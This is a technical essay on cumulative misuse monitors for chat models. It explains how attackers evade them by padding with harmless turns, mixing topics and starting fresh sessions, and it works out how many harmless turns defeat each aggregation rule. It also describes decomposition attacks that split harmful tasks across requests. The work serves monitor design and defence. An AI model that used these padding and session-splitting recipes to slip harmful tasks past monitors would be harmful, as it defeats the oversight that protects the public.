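# Padding, topic mixing and fresh sessions: how cumulative harm scores are evaded and which designs resist

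## How a conversation monitor adds up evidence, and three ways to defeat the sum

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually run a misuse monitor, a program that reads what users ask and often what the model answers. It blocks a request or passes it to a reviewer when something looks harmful. Most monitors check one message at a time, or one message with its reply, so they can catch harm contained in a single message but miss a harmful project spread over thirty messages, each of which an honest person might also have sent.

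A cumulative monitor adds each weak sign of harm to a running score and raises an alarm when the score gets too high. Its designers have to decide how to add up the signs and how much activity to cover, knowing that some users will try to keep the score low.

### Why one message is not enough

In a decomposition attack, an attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of fraudsters who wanted remote jobs under fake identities and asked chatbots for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as thousands of honest applicants do. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a larger case reported by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Attackers aimed Claude's coding agent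 at thirty targets and used an outside program to split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic found the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

The 2025 benchmark also measured how well a classifier can detect an attack from a single request. Brown and colleagues tested whether Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety classifier, could distinguish fragments of questions that leading models refuse from fragments of questions they answer. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier reached 0.60 on the fragments and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts (prompts written to trick a model into a forbidden answer). Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the figures to 0.76 and 0.89, but the fragments were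 still harder to detect.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines risk accumulation by three conditions. The conversation as a whole breaks a policy, every turn scores below the limit for single turns, and some score computed over the history crosses a separate limit. The last condition excludes conversations whose history contains no usable evidence.

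*SafeDream* (2026), which describes a detector for gradual attacks, explains why adding up weak signs helps. The risk score of a single turn is noisy, but during an attack the scores are persistently above their normal level, while in a harmless conversation they fluctuate around it. Some production defences already use the conversation history without keeping a running total. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, describes a classifier that judges each piece of output within its full conversation, because a piece can look benign out of context.

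### The parts of the monitor, and an example

A turn is one user message, plus the model's reply if the monitor reads replies. The per-turn score measures how suspicious that turn looks, and the scoring method can be very simple. The method in *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) searches each message for phrases from several weighted categories and adds up the weights of the categories that match, to a maximum of 1. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence in which a prompted language model rates each request from 1 to 5.

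The aggregation rule turns many per-turn signals into one verdict. It may be a sum, an average, or a language model that reads the most suspicious turns together. The threshold is the score at which the monitor blocks or escalates. The unit of accumulation is what the score covers: a conversation, an account, a cluster of similar requests, or all of a service's traffic.

A monitor's performance is measured by its recall, the share of attacks it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless conversations it flags. Corll's monitor caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8% recall) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (a 1.20% false positive rate). About one in 18 conversations in that test was an attack. If a live service had one attack in every 10,000 conversations, the same rates would produce about 91 caught attacks and 12,000 false alarms per million conversations.

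The percentages also count different things. *TwinGate* (2026), which presents a monitor for traffic without usable account data, counts an attack as caught if the monitor stops at least one of the attack's requests, but computes false positives per request. Brown and colleagues, in their 2026 work on distributed attacks, count harmless conversations that contain a refusal. The difference matters because a 1% false positive rate per request, with independent errors, gives a harmless user who sends 100 requests a 63% chance of being blocked at least once.

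In an example adapted from Corll, a conversation contains four suspicious turns that score 0.5 each and any number of harmless turns that score 0, and the alarm sounds at 0.7. A monitor that checks each turn separately never fires. A plain sum fires at the second suspicious turn, when it reaches 1.0. A plain average never exceeds 0.5, however long the attacker persists, and each harmless turn lowers it. But a sum that runs for a month also reaches 1.0 for a novelist whose dialogue happens to trip the scorer twice in that time, which causes a false alarm.

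### What each tactic exploits

**Dilution** means adding harmless turns so that the suspicious ones count for less. It exploits the assumption that old or sparse evidence matters less, which is usually sensible. Somebody who used one alarming phrase forty turns ago and has asked about spreadsheets ever since is probably harmless, and long histories take a lot of compute to process. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the most recent 24 messages, counting the model's replies. In the example, padding leaves the four scores at 0.5 but makes them a smaller part of the conversation or spreads them further apart. If they are far enough apart, a fixed-length window never holds two of them at once.

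Good evidence shows that dilution works against some designs. When Brown and colleagues let simulated attackers mix in harmless "distractor" queries, the classifiers' precision fell (a larger share of their alarms were false), and earlier harmful queries dropped out of the window of a monitor that inspected only a user's latest queries. Of the 54 attacks that Corll's monitor missed, 15 were escalating conversations that opened with harmless turns. But *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) presents a defence for AI agents that compresses the history into a fixed set of learned features, and this defence showed no systematic loss of safety when up to eight harmless requests came before a harmful one. The last request in that test was harmful in itself, so the monitor still received one strong signal at the end, whereas the running example contains no turn that is harmful in itself.

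**Interleaving** means mixing unrelated topics into a task so that its purpose is harder to infer. It breaks the assumption that a transcript has one purpose. Mishra and colleagues rely on that assumption in one of their signals, which measures how far the conversation has moved from the intent the user declared at the start. If a conversation keeps switching between tax questions, a recipe and a fragment of the harmful task, that distance jumps at every switch and is a poor indicator of what the user wants.

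Interleaving may use the same added turns as dilution, but it lowers the scores of individual fragments, whereas dilution affects how the monitor combines those scores. A scorer that judges each turn in the context of its neighbours might give a fragment 0.5 when it follows related fragments and 0.2 when it appears between two recipes.

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* Their detector compares the gradients a text produces in a model with a stored pattern typical of unsafe prompts. They tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on human-written attacks and real harmless conversations. The AUC was 0.81 when each user message was scored alone, 0.76 when three messages were joined together, and 0.74 when the whole history was scored as one text. They attribute the drop to unrelated text diluting a sparse signal. On a second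 model, Qwen2.5-7B, scoring the whole history worked best, though no setting exceeded 0.59, so the effect depends on the model used for scoring.

**Context reset** means continuing a task in a new session or account, where the score starts from zero. This breaks the assumption that one counter covers one actor. If the four suspicious turns of the example fall in four separate conversations, each conversation ends at 0.5, and neither the sum nor the average triggers the alarm, even without padding. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, points out that guardrails for AI agents commonly reset at every session, even as the models' context windows grow.

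Keeping the score per account closes this gap until the attacker opens a second account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this would get round their own per-user defence, at some cost to the attacker. A per-account score can also cover too many people. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the requests a service can link from the requests whose answers go to the same recipient. Either group can include requests that the other leaves out. If four colleagues share a login and each triggers the scorer once, the account's total reaches 2.0 even though none of them has attacked anything.

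### What the attacker knows, and what everyone else does

Studies of these monitors mostly assume an attacker who knows a monitor may exist but does not know its settings. Sheta and colleagues withhold the threshold and the stored pattern from the attacker. Hu and colleagues let the attacker choose each message after reading the model's earlier replies. Sun and colleagues give the attacker more freedom. It picks the wording, padding, order and visible identity of every request, and can try again after a block. It learns nothing about the defence except whether the service allowed or blocked each request.

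In the running example, an attacker who faces the plain sum is blocked at the second suspicious turn. The attacker learns that some total has crossed a threshold, but not whether the total was 1.0 or 0.71, or how much each turn contributed. Repeated attempts narrow this down, so a design that relies on a secret threshold gets weaker with every retry the service permits. In a harsher test, Brown and colleagues removed the secrecy altogether by giving a red team (people hired or invited to attack a system) two months with full view of how their monitor worked.

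Evasion is harder to detect because harmless users do the same things for their own reasons, such as changing the subject. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classified user messages in multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs. About 40% were new requests, a category that covers new topics, unrelated input and substantial rewordings. New requests became less common as conversations went on, and after the fifth turn, 83% of messages were attempts to improve an earlier answer. A topic change late in a long conversation is therefore somewhat unusual, but it is only weak evidence of evasion.

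Harmless users also open new chats often. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that the median conversation is two turns long in both WildChat and another large collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, though it may well count a message and its reply as two turns. Some providers encourage fresh starts. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* advises programmers to clear the conversation between tasks, because every later turn sends the old material to the model again, which costs money. A monitor that treated a fresh session as a warning sign would penalise customers who follow this advice.

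Harmless users also ask sensitive questions. Corll's 121 false alarms came from role-play, fiction with authority figures in it, and ordinary discussion of what AI systems can do. Sun and colleagues collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same capabilities that attackers request in the steps of an attack. These "matched controls" are the hardest harmless cases because recognising the requested capability isn't enough to tell them from attack steps. Tests that leave out this kind of traffic can be badly misleading. Sheta and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 9% of the polite, machine-written conversations in their first test set but 91% of real ones.

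### Evidence that the scorer never registered

The example assumes that the scorer gives each of the four turns 0.5. If it gives them 0 instead, their sum, average and maximum are all 0, and no rule that receives only these scores can distinguish the attack from a conversation about gardening.

In practice, Corll's phrase search caught none of the attacks in two collections where the attackers used deliberately innocuous language. Sheta and colleagues tried their detector on 149 successful attacks by Crescendo, an automated method that starts with innocent questions and escalates step by step. The detector had an AUC of 0.50 when it scored each message separately and 0.31 when it scored three messages joined together, meaning that in the second case the attacks usually scored as safer than ordinary chats. This is partly because the detector reads only the user's messages, while the harmful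 content appeared in the model's replies.

Such results rest on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that no processing of a signal can add information about its source. Azarafrooz applies it to security teams that search logs for past attacks, when earlier stages have already erased part of the evidence. Sun and colleagues apply it to everything a service computes from the requests it receives, however sophisticated the computation.

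The theorem does not rule out a better scorer, though, if the text still contains information that the scores lost. On 240 test conversations of eight user turns each, Mishra and colleagues combined three hand-built signals into one score and got an AUC of 0.60, while a small general-purpose model, GPT-4o-mini, read the full transcripts and separated attacks from harmless conversations perfectly. Templates generated those conversations, which probably inflated GPT-4o-mini's result. On a second set, with attacks written by people, one open guard model reached an AUC of 0.997 and another reached 0.695. A builder whose monitor's recall has stopped improving should therefore look at the per-turn scores of known attacks before changing the formula that adds them up. Raising the scorer's sensitivity can add false alarms, and *THRD* warns that an oversensitive scorer passes these on to every later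 stage.

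## Rules that let old evidence fade, and what harmless turns do to them

Some aggregation rules let evidence fade, because a harmless turn lowers the score or pushes an old suspicious turn out of the calculation. Most rules that a builder would try first work this way, since otherwise a regular customer's accidental hits would add up to a false alarm. However, enough padding will stop any of these rules from raising an alarm, and the amount needed can be calculated in advance from the rule's formula.

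The calculations below use the running example of four suspicious turns that score 0.5 each, harmless turns that score 0, and an alarm at 0.7. They assume that the monitor recomputes its score after every turn, so harmless turns help the attacker only if they come before or between the suspicious ones.

### Averages

A plain average divides the sum of the scores by the number of turns, so adding one harmless turn to a conversation of n turns multiplies the average by n/(n+1). The four suspicious turns average 0.5, and a fifth, harmless turn brings this down to 0.4.

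Even without padding, this average never reaches 0.7, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest single score. Corll calls this the weighted-average ceiling, and it holds for any positive weights. If each turn i has a weight wᵢ and a score sᵢ, the average is Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ. When every score equals s, s factors out of the top sum and the weights cancel, so the average is s however many turns there are. When the scores differ, replacing each one with the highest raises the average to that score, so the original average must be lower. An average therefore adds nothing to a check of single turns at the same threshold, since some turn must already have reached 0.7 whenever the average does.

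Corll tried an average whose weights rise from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the latest. Of nine handwritten attacks, five scored between 0.3 and 0.5, although every user turn in them matched a suspicious phrase. Giving recent turns more weight makes the score follow the user's current behavior, but it also gives recent padding more influence. In the running example, adding a harmless turn at the start lowers this average from 0.5 to 0.43, while adding one at the end lowers it to 0.37.

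A lower threshold helps only a little. With an alarm at 0.3, the plain average still catches the example after two harmless opening turns (2/6 = 0.33) but misses it after three (2/7 = 0.29). The same threshold also flags everyone whose first message scores 0.5, because the average of one turn is that turn's score.

### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's replacement starts from the highest single score and adds to it:

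score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns that match a suspicious phrase + 0.15 × number of phrase categories beyond the first

The persistence factor is 0.45. The formula also adds 0.2 when scores rise over three or more consecutive turns, and 0.7 when a user keeps resending nearly the same message. The total cannot exceed 1.

If the four suspicious turns of the example all match one category and earn no bonus, they score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. Adding five harmless turns lowers the matching share to 4/9 and the score to exactly 0.70, which still triggers a block. A sixth lowers the share to 4/10 and the score to 0.68, and the conversation goes through. The harmless turns have to come first, because a single turn can change the share sharply early in a conversation. One 0.5 turn among the first two gives 0.5 + 0.45 × 1/2 = 0.725, which triggers a block.

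Padding lowers only the matching share. The highest score and the category count never fall, so the amount of padding needed depends heavily on the kind of attack. If the suspicious turns span two categories and the highest score is still 0.5, the attacker needs 33 harmless turns instead of six. With three categories, the score stays at 0.8 or above however long the conversation is. Less padding is needed for some of Corll's categories, which carry a weight of only 0.3. Four such turns in a row score 0.75, and one harmless turn lowers that to 0.66. The two bonuses depend on consecutive turns, so a harmless turn in the middle of a run can also cancel them.

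This arithmetic explains all 54 attacks that the formula missed in Corll's test of 10,654 conversations (90.8% recall, 1.20% false positives). Of these, 39 stayed within one low-weight category and did not match on every turn, and the other 15 opened with harmless turns. In both groups, dilution left too small a share of matching turns.

These figures are weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a deliberate attacker. Corll assembled 579 of the 588 attacks by script, using sentences that fell into the monitor's phrase categories, and did not adjust the padding to the threshold. Even so, 15 of the 100 attacks built with harmless openings escaped detection.

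Raising the persistence factor adds some resistance. Recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8% when the factor went from 0.375 to 0.400, because 0.3 + 0.4 is exactly the threshold, so persistent attacks in the low-weight categories all became detectable. The false positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. At 0.6, recall was 95.9%, the false positive rate was 1.51%, and the padding needed in the running example rises from six harmless turns to nine.

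Corll's test set also contains 60 conversations with one suspicious turn among three or four harmless ones, which Corll labelled benign. The formula flagged none of them, as intended. A single 0.5 turn among three harmless ones, for example, scores 0.61. The formula is therefore designed to tolerate sparse evidence, but dilution exploits the same tolerance, because a patient attacker can keep the suspicious turns equally sparse. Before choosing a rule, a builder has to decide how to label such conversations, because a test set that labels them all benign favours the rule that is easiest to dilute.

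### Sliding windows

A sliding window adds up only the latest L scores. A harmless turn lowers this sum only when it pushes a suspicious turn out of the window. In the example, the alarm goes off only if the window holds two suspicious turns at once. A ten-turn window never does if nine harmless turns separate each suspicious turn from the next, and this spacing takes 27 harmless turns in total.

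Engineers have studied the same rule as a defence against falsified sensor readings. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) presents the window as a middle ground between testing single readings and CUSUM. A window of length one tests each reading alone, and longer windows behave more like CUSUM, though without its reset to zero. The paper also covers the case of an attacker who holds the sum exactly at the threshold. With a ten-turn window and a threshold of 0.7, an attacker with such fine control could average almost 0.07 per turn indefinitely.

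Scoring several turns as one joined text can also dilute the evidence inside the window. Sheta and colleagues found this with Llama 3.1 8B but not with Qwen2.5-7B. In conversations of seven or more user turns, their detector's AUC on Llama was 0.86 for windows of one or two messages and 0.74 for the whole history. The detector keeps the highest score of any window, so this drop does not come from forgetting old alarms. Sheta and colleagues also tried to subtract the influence of the surrounding context, but this lowered the AUC of three-message windows from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72, so the subtraction evidently removed part of the unsafe signal too.

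La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, proved that no fixed window of recent prompts is enough in general, however well the defender reads the prompts inside it. Their proof uses a request that is useful to answer in one conversation but completes something harmful in another. If the messages that distinguish the two conversations lie outside the window, the defender sees the same input in both and has to treat them alike. It can refuse both, which fails the honest user, or answer both, which lets some attacks succeed. This is a worst-case result and does not estimate how often real attacks have that structure.

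According to La Malfa and colleagues, the defender instead needs a state that it updates at every turn and that carries the safety-relevant facts forward. Decaying sums and CUSUM keep such a state, but it is a single number. An exact state may need exponentially many different values, so a single running total can easily lose something that matters.

### Decaying sums

A decaying sum multiplies the old total by a factor below 1 and adds the new score. With a factor of 0.9, each harmless turn removes a tenth of the total. Old evidence never vanishes, but after seven harmless turns less than half of it remains.

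Suppose that every k-th turn scores s and the others score 0. Just after a suspicious turn, the total consists of s from that turn, s × 0.9ᵏ from the suspicious turn before it, s × 0.9²ᵏ from the one before that, and so on. This is a geometric series, and its sum approaches

long-run peak = s / (1 − 0.9ᵏ)

With s = 0.5, the score peaks at 5.0 if every turn is suspicious (k = 1), 1.22 if every fifth turn is, and 0.77 if every tenth turn is, all above the alarm threshold of 0.7. The peak is still 0.73 at k = 11, but at k = 12 it is 0.697 and the alarm never sounds. An attacker therefore needs eleven harmless turns between consecutive suspicious turns, or 33 in total for the four suspicious turns in the example.

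A factor closer to 1 forces the attacker to use more padding. At 0.99, the attacker needs 124 harmless turns between suspicious ones. But two accidental hits up to 91 turns apart also raise an alarm, and a novelist or a nurse could easily produce those.

The decaying sum is closely related to the exponentially weighted moving average, which is subject to the weighted-average ceiling. This average combines, for example, 10% of the new score with 90% of the old average. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review, lists a version of it alongside CUSUM and moving windows. With these weights and a start from zero, the average is always one tenth of the decaying sum with factor 0.9. A threshold of 0.7 on the average is therefore equivalent to 7.0 on the sum, but even an unbroken run of suspicious turns in the example never takes the sum above 5.0. A builder who inherits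 such a monitor can get around the ceiling by lowering only the threshold.

If the total fades with clock time instead of with each turn, a user can lower it by waiting, but not by padding the conversation with harmless turns.

### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, comes from industrial quality control, where it detects small, lasting shifts in a process. Its rule is:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + turn score − allowance)

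The allowance is a fixed amount that the monitor subtracts from the total at every turn. A suspicious turn raises the total by its score minus the allowance. A harmless turn that scores 0 lowers the total by the allowance, but never below zero.

If a suspicious turn adds a to the total, a harmless turn subtracts c, and a share p of all turns is suspicious, the total changes on average by pa − (1 − p)c per turn, as long as it stays above zero. The average change is negative when p is below c/(a + c). For a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.25, the break-even share is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. An attacker who keeps fewer than one turn in five suspicious, and spaces those turns evenly, can then continue for as long as the service allows.

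In the running example, an allowance of 0.1 gives the same ratio, since each suspicious turn adds 0.4 and each harmless turn subtracts 0.1. With three harmless turns between one suspicious turn and the next, the total peaks at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and then 0.7, and the alarm sounds at the fourth peak. With four, the total returns to zero each time and never exceeds 0.4. An attacker who needs only four suspicious turns can avoid the alarm with ten harmless turns in total, because the attack can end before the total reaches the threshold.

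The floor at zero protects against padding at the start of a conversation. A hundred harmless opening turns leave the total at zero, so the next suspicious turns count in full. Without the floor, those opening turns would lower the total to 10 points below zero, which would offset the first 10 points from later suspicious turns. Peak plus accumulation has a similar weakness, since a long harmless opening lowers the share of matching turns for the rest of the conversation.

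CUSUM's other advantage is that it can detect weak but persistent signals. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies it to the words of a single prompt to find text that stays slightly less predictable than normal. In one example from the paper, the CUSUM total crosses its threshold while an average over short windows never reaches its own.

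Research on control systems has also examined how an attacker might stay below the CUSUM threshold. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes an attacker who alternates between attacking and waiting, which is a form of dilution. Because the measurements are random, this attacker can control the total only on average and has to aim below the real threshold. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) notes that an attacker who wants to stay exactly at the threshold has to know the current total, and therefore every observation since the detector started. The paper counts this as a security advantage over detectors without memory. The advantage is smaller in a chat, because the attacker wrote all the messages and can guess that the total started at zero. The main unknown is how the scorer rated each turn.

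The table compares the four rules that can catch the example at a threshold of 0.7. The middle column covers an honest user with two accidental hits of 0.5 in the same phrase category. The last column gives the share of suspicious turns an attacker can keep up indefinitely with well-placed padding.

| Rule and setting | Two accidental hits cause an alarm if | Share of suspicious turns tolerated |
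|---|---|---|
| Peak plus accumulation, persistence factor 0.45 | one is in the first two turns, or both are in the first four | just under 44% |
| Sliding sum over ten turns | at most eight harmless turns separate them | 10% |
| Decaying sum, factor 0.9 | at most seven harmless turns separate them | about 8% |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.1 | at most one harmless turn separates them | 20% |

The settings are illustrative, so the table is not a ranking of the rules. CUSUM tolerates more here than the sliding sum because it has a large allowance, which also keeps it from flagging most users with two accidental hits. A builder can lower the tolerated share with a longer window, a decay factor closer to 1 or a smaller allowance. Each of these changes, taken to the limit, produces a plain sum, which is a monotone rule, meaning that a harmless turn can never lower its score.

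### CUSUM monitors in tests

The detector in *SafeDream* uses the internal activations of a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate a risk r between 0 and 1 for each turn. It converts r to log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), and feeds these into CUSUM. The allowance is the average log-odds of harmless conversations. When the total is close to the alarm level, a small model simulates eight attack continuations and eight harmless ones, each three turns long. If the two groups end far apart, the detector raises the alarm early.

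On XGuard-Train, a collection of about 30,000 machine-generated attacks, the detector caught 88.7% of attacks and flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. On average, it raised the alarm 1.11 turns before the model first gave a harmful answer. Without CUSUM, recall rose to 93.8% and the false positive rate to 13.8%. The running sum therefore mainly prevented false alarms in this system, though it also made the detector miss some attacks. The detector also reached an AUC of 0.915 on SafeMTData, one of the two collections on which Corll's phrase search caught nothing. An aggregation rule can thus detect gradual escalation when its scorer picks up subtler signs of harm.

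*SafeDream* reports no test against padding. The XGuard-Train attacks average about five turns, and the harmless conversations used for comparison are about as long. Judging from its formula, an ordinary harmless turn would leave the total roughly unchanged, because the allowance equals the harmless average. Only turns that look safer than average would lower the total, but they could lower it a lot because log-odds have a wide range. If the harmless average is −3, a mildly suspicious turn with r = 0.2 adds 1.6 points, while a very safe turn with r = 0.001 removes 3.9, enough to cancel two of the suspicious turns.

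An allowance set at the harmless average can also cause false alarms in long conversations, because the total then drifts randomly above zero during harmless use instead of tending to fall. In a simple model where each turn is equally likely to raise or lower the total by one unit, it reaches a threshold of five units after 30 turns on average. Conversations of about five turns are too short to reveal this problem. A larger allowance would prevent it, but would again tolerate a share of suspicious turns.

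CUSUM can fail without any padding if the suspicious turns never score above the allowance. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, predicted this for persona and role-play attacks, in which every turn is polite and the harm lies in the framing that the turns build together. The audit's CUSUM monitors flagged clean records slightly more often (523 of 3,474, or 15.1%) than attack records (306 of 2,526, or 12.1%). These figures combine a keyword scorer with a language-model scorer, and the two may have failed for different reasons. In either case, changing the allowance would not have made such scores useful.

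### Combining turn scores with a reading of the history

The defence in *THRD* keeps very little in its running score and relies on a language model to reread the conversation. The formula adds a history term to the rating of each new request, which runs from 1 to 5. This term is based on two yes-or-no judgments from the previous turn: whether the conversation up to that point looked like an attack, and whether the model's last reply might have helped with one. The term counts in full when the new request is rated 1, and its weight falls steadily to zero at a rating of 5. This is sensible protection against padding, because history matters most when the current turn looks harmless. The formula also adds a small bonus when the combined score has not fallen over three consecutive turns.

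A harmless turn can still remove part of this evidence. The judgment of the last reply covers only that reply, so the next harmless exchange replaces it, and a drop in the score cancels the bonus. Only the judgment of the whole conversation remains. Testing is needed to show whether a model still recognises an attack after thirty turns about recipes, because the formula does not determine this.

Once the score triggers a refusal, the defence also refuses every later turn, so padding after that doesn't help the attacker. In a test with Llama-3-8B, switching off this permanent refusal raised the attack success rate from 1.6% to 5.2%, and removing the judgment of the whole conversation raised it to 26.1%.

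Two automated multi-turn attacks succeeded in 73% to 100% of cases without a defence and in 0.2% to 4.0% with this one. The analysis takes about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single RTX 4090 graphics card, most of it spent rereading the history. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refusals rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models tested. But XSTest consists of single prompts, so it does not measure how often a long, harmless conversation would end in permanent refusal.

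*THRD* does not test padding either. One of the two attacks ran for at most seven turns, and in nearly all of its attempts the defence first refused within three. The paper acknowledges that attacks spread over much longer conversations may be harder to stop. It does test shuffling the history before it reaches the judge, though this adds no harmless material. Attack success rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other, so the judge evidently does not depend much on the order of the turns.

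The defence in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, which was tested with added harmless turns, also rereads the whole history before each of the agent's actions. On 365 multi-turn attack tasks, 55 of which also supplied its training examples, it cut attack success from 48–66% to 0–8%, depending on the model. The separate padding test added at most eight harmless turns, all at the start of the conversation. In the running example, eight opening turns are enough to defeat peak plus accumulation, but they have no effect on a sliding sum, a decaying sum or CUSUM, which lose evidence only when harmless turns fall between the suspicious ones.

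## Rules that never forget, and the false alarms they cost

A monotone rule makes dilution useless because harmless turns can't lower its score. But an honest user's accidental hits also stay on the record, and in a long enough conversation they will add up to a false alarm.

### Rules that padding cannot lower

The simplest monotone rule takes the highest score of any turn. Extra turns can't lower the maximum, so padding has no effect. However, the maximum doesn't accumulate. In the running example it stays at 0.5 from the first suspicious turn to the fourth, so an alarm set at 0.7 never sounds. Any attack that fits Mishra and colleagues' definition of risk accumulation gets past this rule, because that definition requires every turn to stay below the single-turn limit.

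Adding up the k highest scores gives the same protection and does accumulate evidence, though from at most k turns. A new turn either falls outside the top k or replaces a lower score, so the total can't fall. With k = 3, the example reaches 1.0 at the second suspicious turn and raises the alarm. A hundred harmless turns that score 0.05 each add up to 5.0 in a plain sum but only 0.15 under this rule. Because only the top k scores count, the rule also misses attacks made up of many faint signs. If every turn of an attack scores 0.2, the total stops at 0.6 however long the attack goes on.

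A count of hits is the number of turns so far that have scored above some level, say 0.4, and it never goes down. An alarm set at three hits would sound at the third suspicious turn of the example. But a turn that scores 0.39 adds nothing, and one that scores 0.95 adds no more than one that scores 0.41, so a builder would normally also run a single-turn check.

Some monitors score short windows of text and keep the highest score. Applied to turns, this is the sliding sum again, which is only partly monotone. Harmless turns before or after the suspicious ones can't lower the maximum, but 27 well-placed harmless turns between them still defeat a ten-turn window.

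The rule is more useful inside a single long message. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tried it on probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues combined it with learned weights over windows of ten tokens (word fragments). They also built a probe that takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned signals, so that a short harmful passage isn't averaged away in a long prompt. This protects against padding within a turn, which a rule that receives only one score per turn can't counter.

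A flag that stays set once raised, like the permanent refusal in *THRD*, can make any rule irreversible. It only helps after the score crosses the threshold, so an attacker who keeps the score below it never sets the flag. It also makes every false alarm permanent, which gives honest users a reason to start a new session.

All these guarantees assume that harmless turns score zero or more and leave the scores of other turns unchanged. A sum of log-odds is not monotone, because log-odds can be negative. A sum of scores from a model that reads each turn in context is not monotone either, because an unrelated neighbouring turn can make a fragment look less harmful.

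### How false alarms grow with length

Suppose that each harmless turn registers a hit with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, and that three hits raise the alarm. The probability of a false alarm in a conversation of n turns is then 1 minus the probabilities of zero, one and two hits:

1 − 0.99ⁿ − n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ − [n(n − 1)/2] × 0.01² × 0.99ⁿ⁻²

This gives 0.1% for 20 turns and 32% for 200. While hits are still rare, the probability grows roughly with the cube of the number of turns, because the number of possible sets of three turns grows that way too.

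| Turns | False alarms with an alarm at three hits | Hits required to keep false alarms at about 0.1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 3 |
| 50 | 1.4% | 5 |
| 100 | 7.9% | 6 |
| 200 | 32% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 22 |

Few conversations reach 1,000 turns, but someone who sends 20 messages every working day from one account will send 1,000 in ten weeks. A count that never fades can therefore work well for single conversations but flag nearly every regular customer when the builder extends it to accounts.

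Requiring more hits in longer conversations, as in the last column, limits false alarms but makes padding work again. At 50 turns the alarm needs five hits, so the running example gets through if its four suspicious turns follow 46 harmless ones. At 200 turns an attacker can get seven hits without triggering it. The real false alarm rate would also be somewhat higher for a monitor that checks after every turn, because it has several chances to misfire as the threshold rises.

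A threshold that rises in direct proportion to length turns the count back into an average, since a threshold of three hits per hundred turns is the same as a threshold of 3%. The thresholds in the table rise more slowly, and for very long histories they approach one hit per hundred turns plus a margin for chance. An attacker who stays at one hit per hundred turns has the same hit count as an honest user, so no rule that only counts hits can separate the two.

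Assuming independent hits underestimates false alarms for some users and overestimates them for others. Suppose one user in ten is a novelist or a nurse whose turns register a hit 10% of the time, and everyone else's turns never do. The average is still 1% per turn, but the three-hit alarm now flags 3.2% of 20-turn conversations instead of 0.1%. At 200 turns it flags about 10% of conversations instead of 32%, but that 10% includes nearly every conversation with a novelist or nurse. A builder who checks only the overall rate would miss that the monitor has become unusable for these users.

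Conversation length also distorts tests. Mishra and colleagues point out that every gradual attack in their CoSafe data had three user turns, while every direct attack, the comparison group, had one. Counting turns separates the two groups perfectly, so a sum that merely grows with length could look like a good detector of gradual attacks. Sheta and colleagues recommend testing on harmless conversations of the same length as the attacks and setting thresholds on the service's own traffic.

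### What spam filters and malware detectors gave up

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied spammers who diluted their emails with words typical of legitimate mail. The filters gave each word a weight, positive if it suggested spam and negative if it suggested legitimate mail, and compared the sum with a threshold. Enough words with negative weights could therefore cancel any amount of evidence of spam.

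With the filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, an attacker who guessed which words would make spam look legitimate had to add 112 of them to get half of the blocked spam past one common type of filter, and 149 to get it past another. An attacker who could send test messages needed 29 and 9 words respectively, but finding them took more than 60,000 tests. Adding random dictionary words backfired because spammers already used them so often.

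Frequent retraining was the only remedy that worked for Lowd and Meek. It restored roughly the original performance because overused good words stopped counting as good. Chat monitors would probably gain less from retraining. Padding can be about anything, and honest users write the same harmless turns, so there is no short list of overused words to learn.

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, tried scoring parts of a message separately. Multiple-instance learning treats an example as a bag of parts and labels the bag positive if at least one part is positive. Their best version sorted the words of each email into spam-like, neutral and legitimate groups, which separated added good words from the spam-like ones. When they added 500 good words to half of the spam messages, this version's recall at a fixed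 precision of 90% fell from 96.3% to 92.7%, while the recall of an ordinary logistic regression fell from 98.6% to 56.7%.

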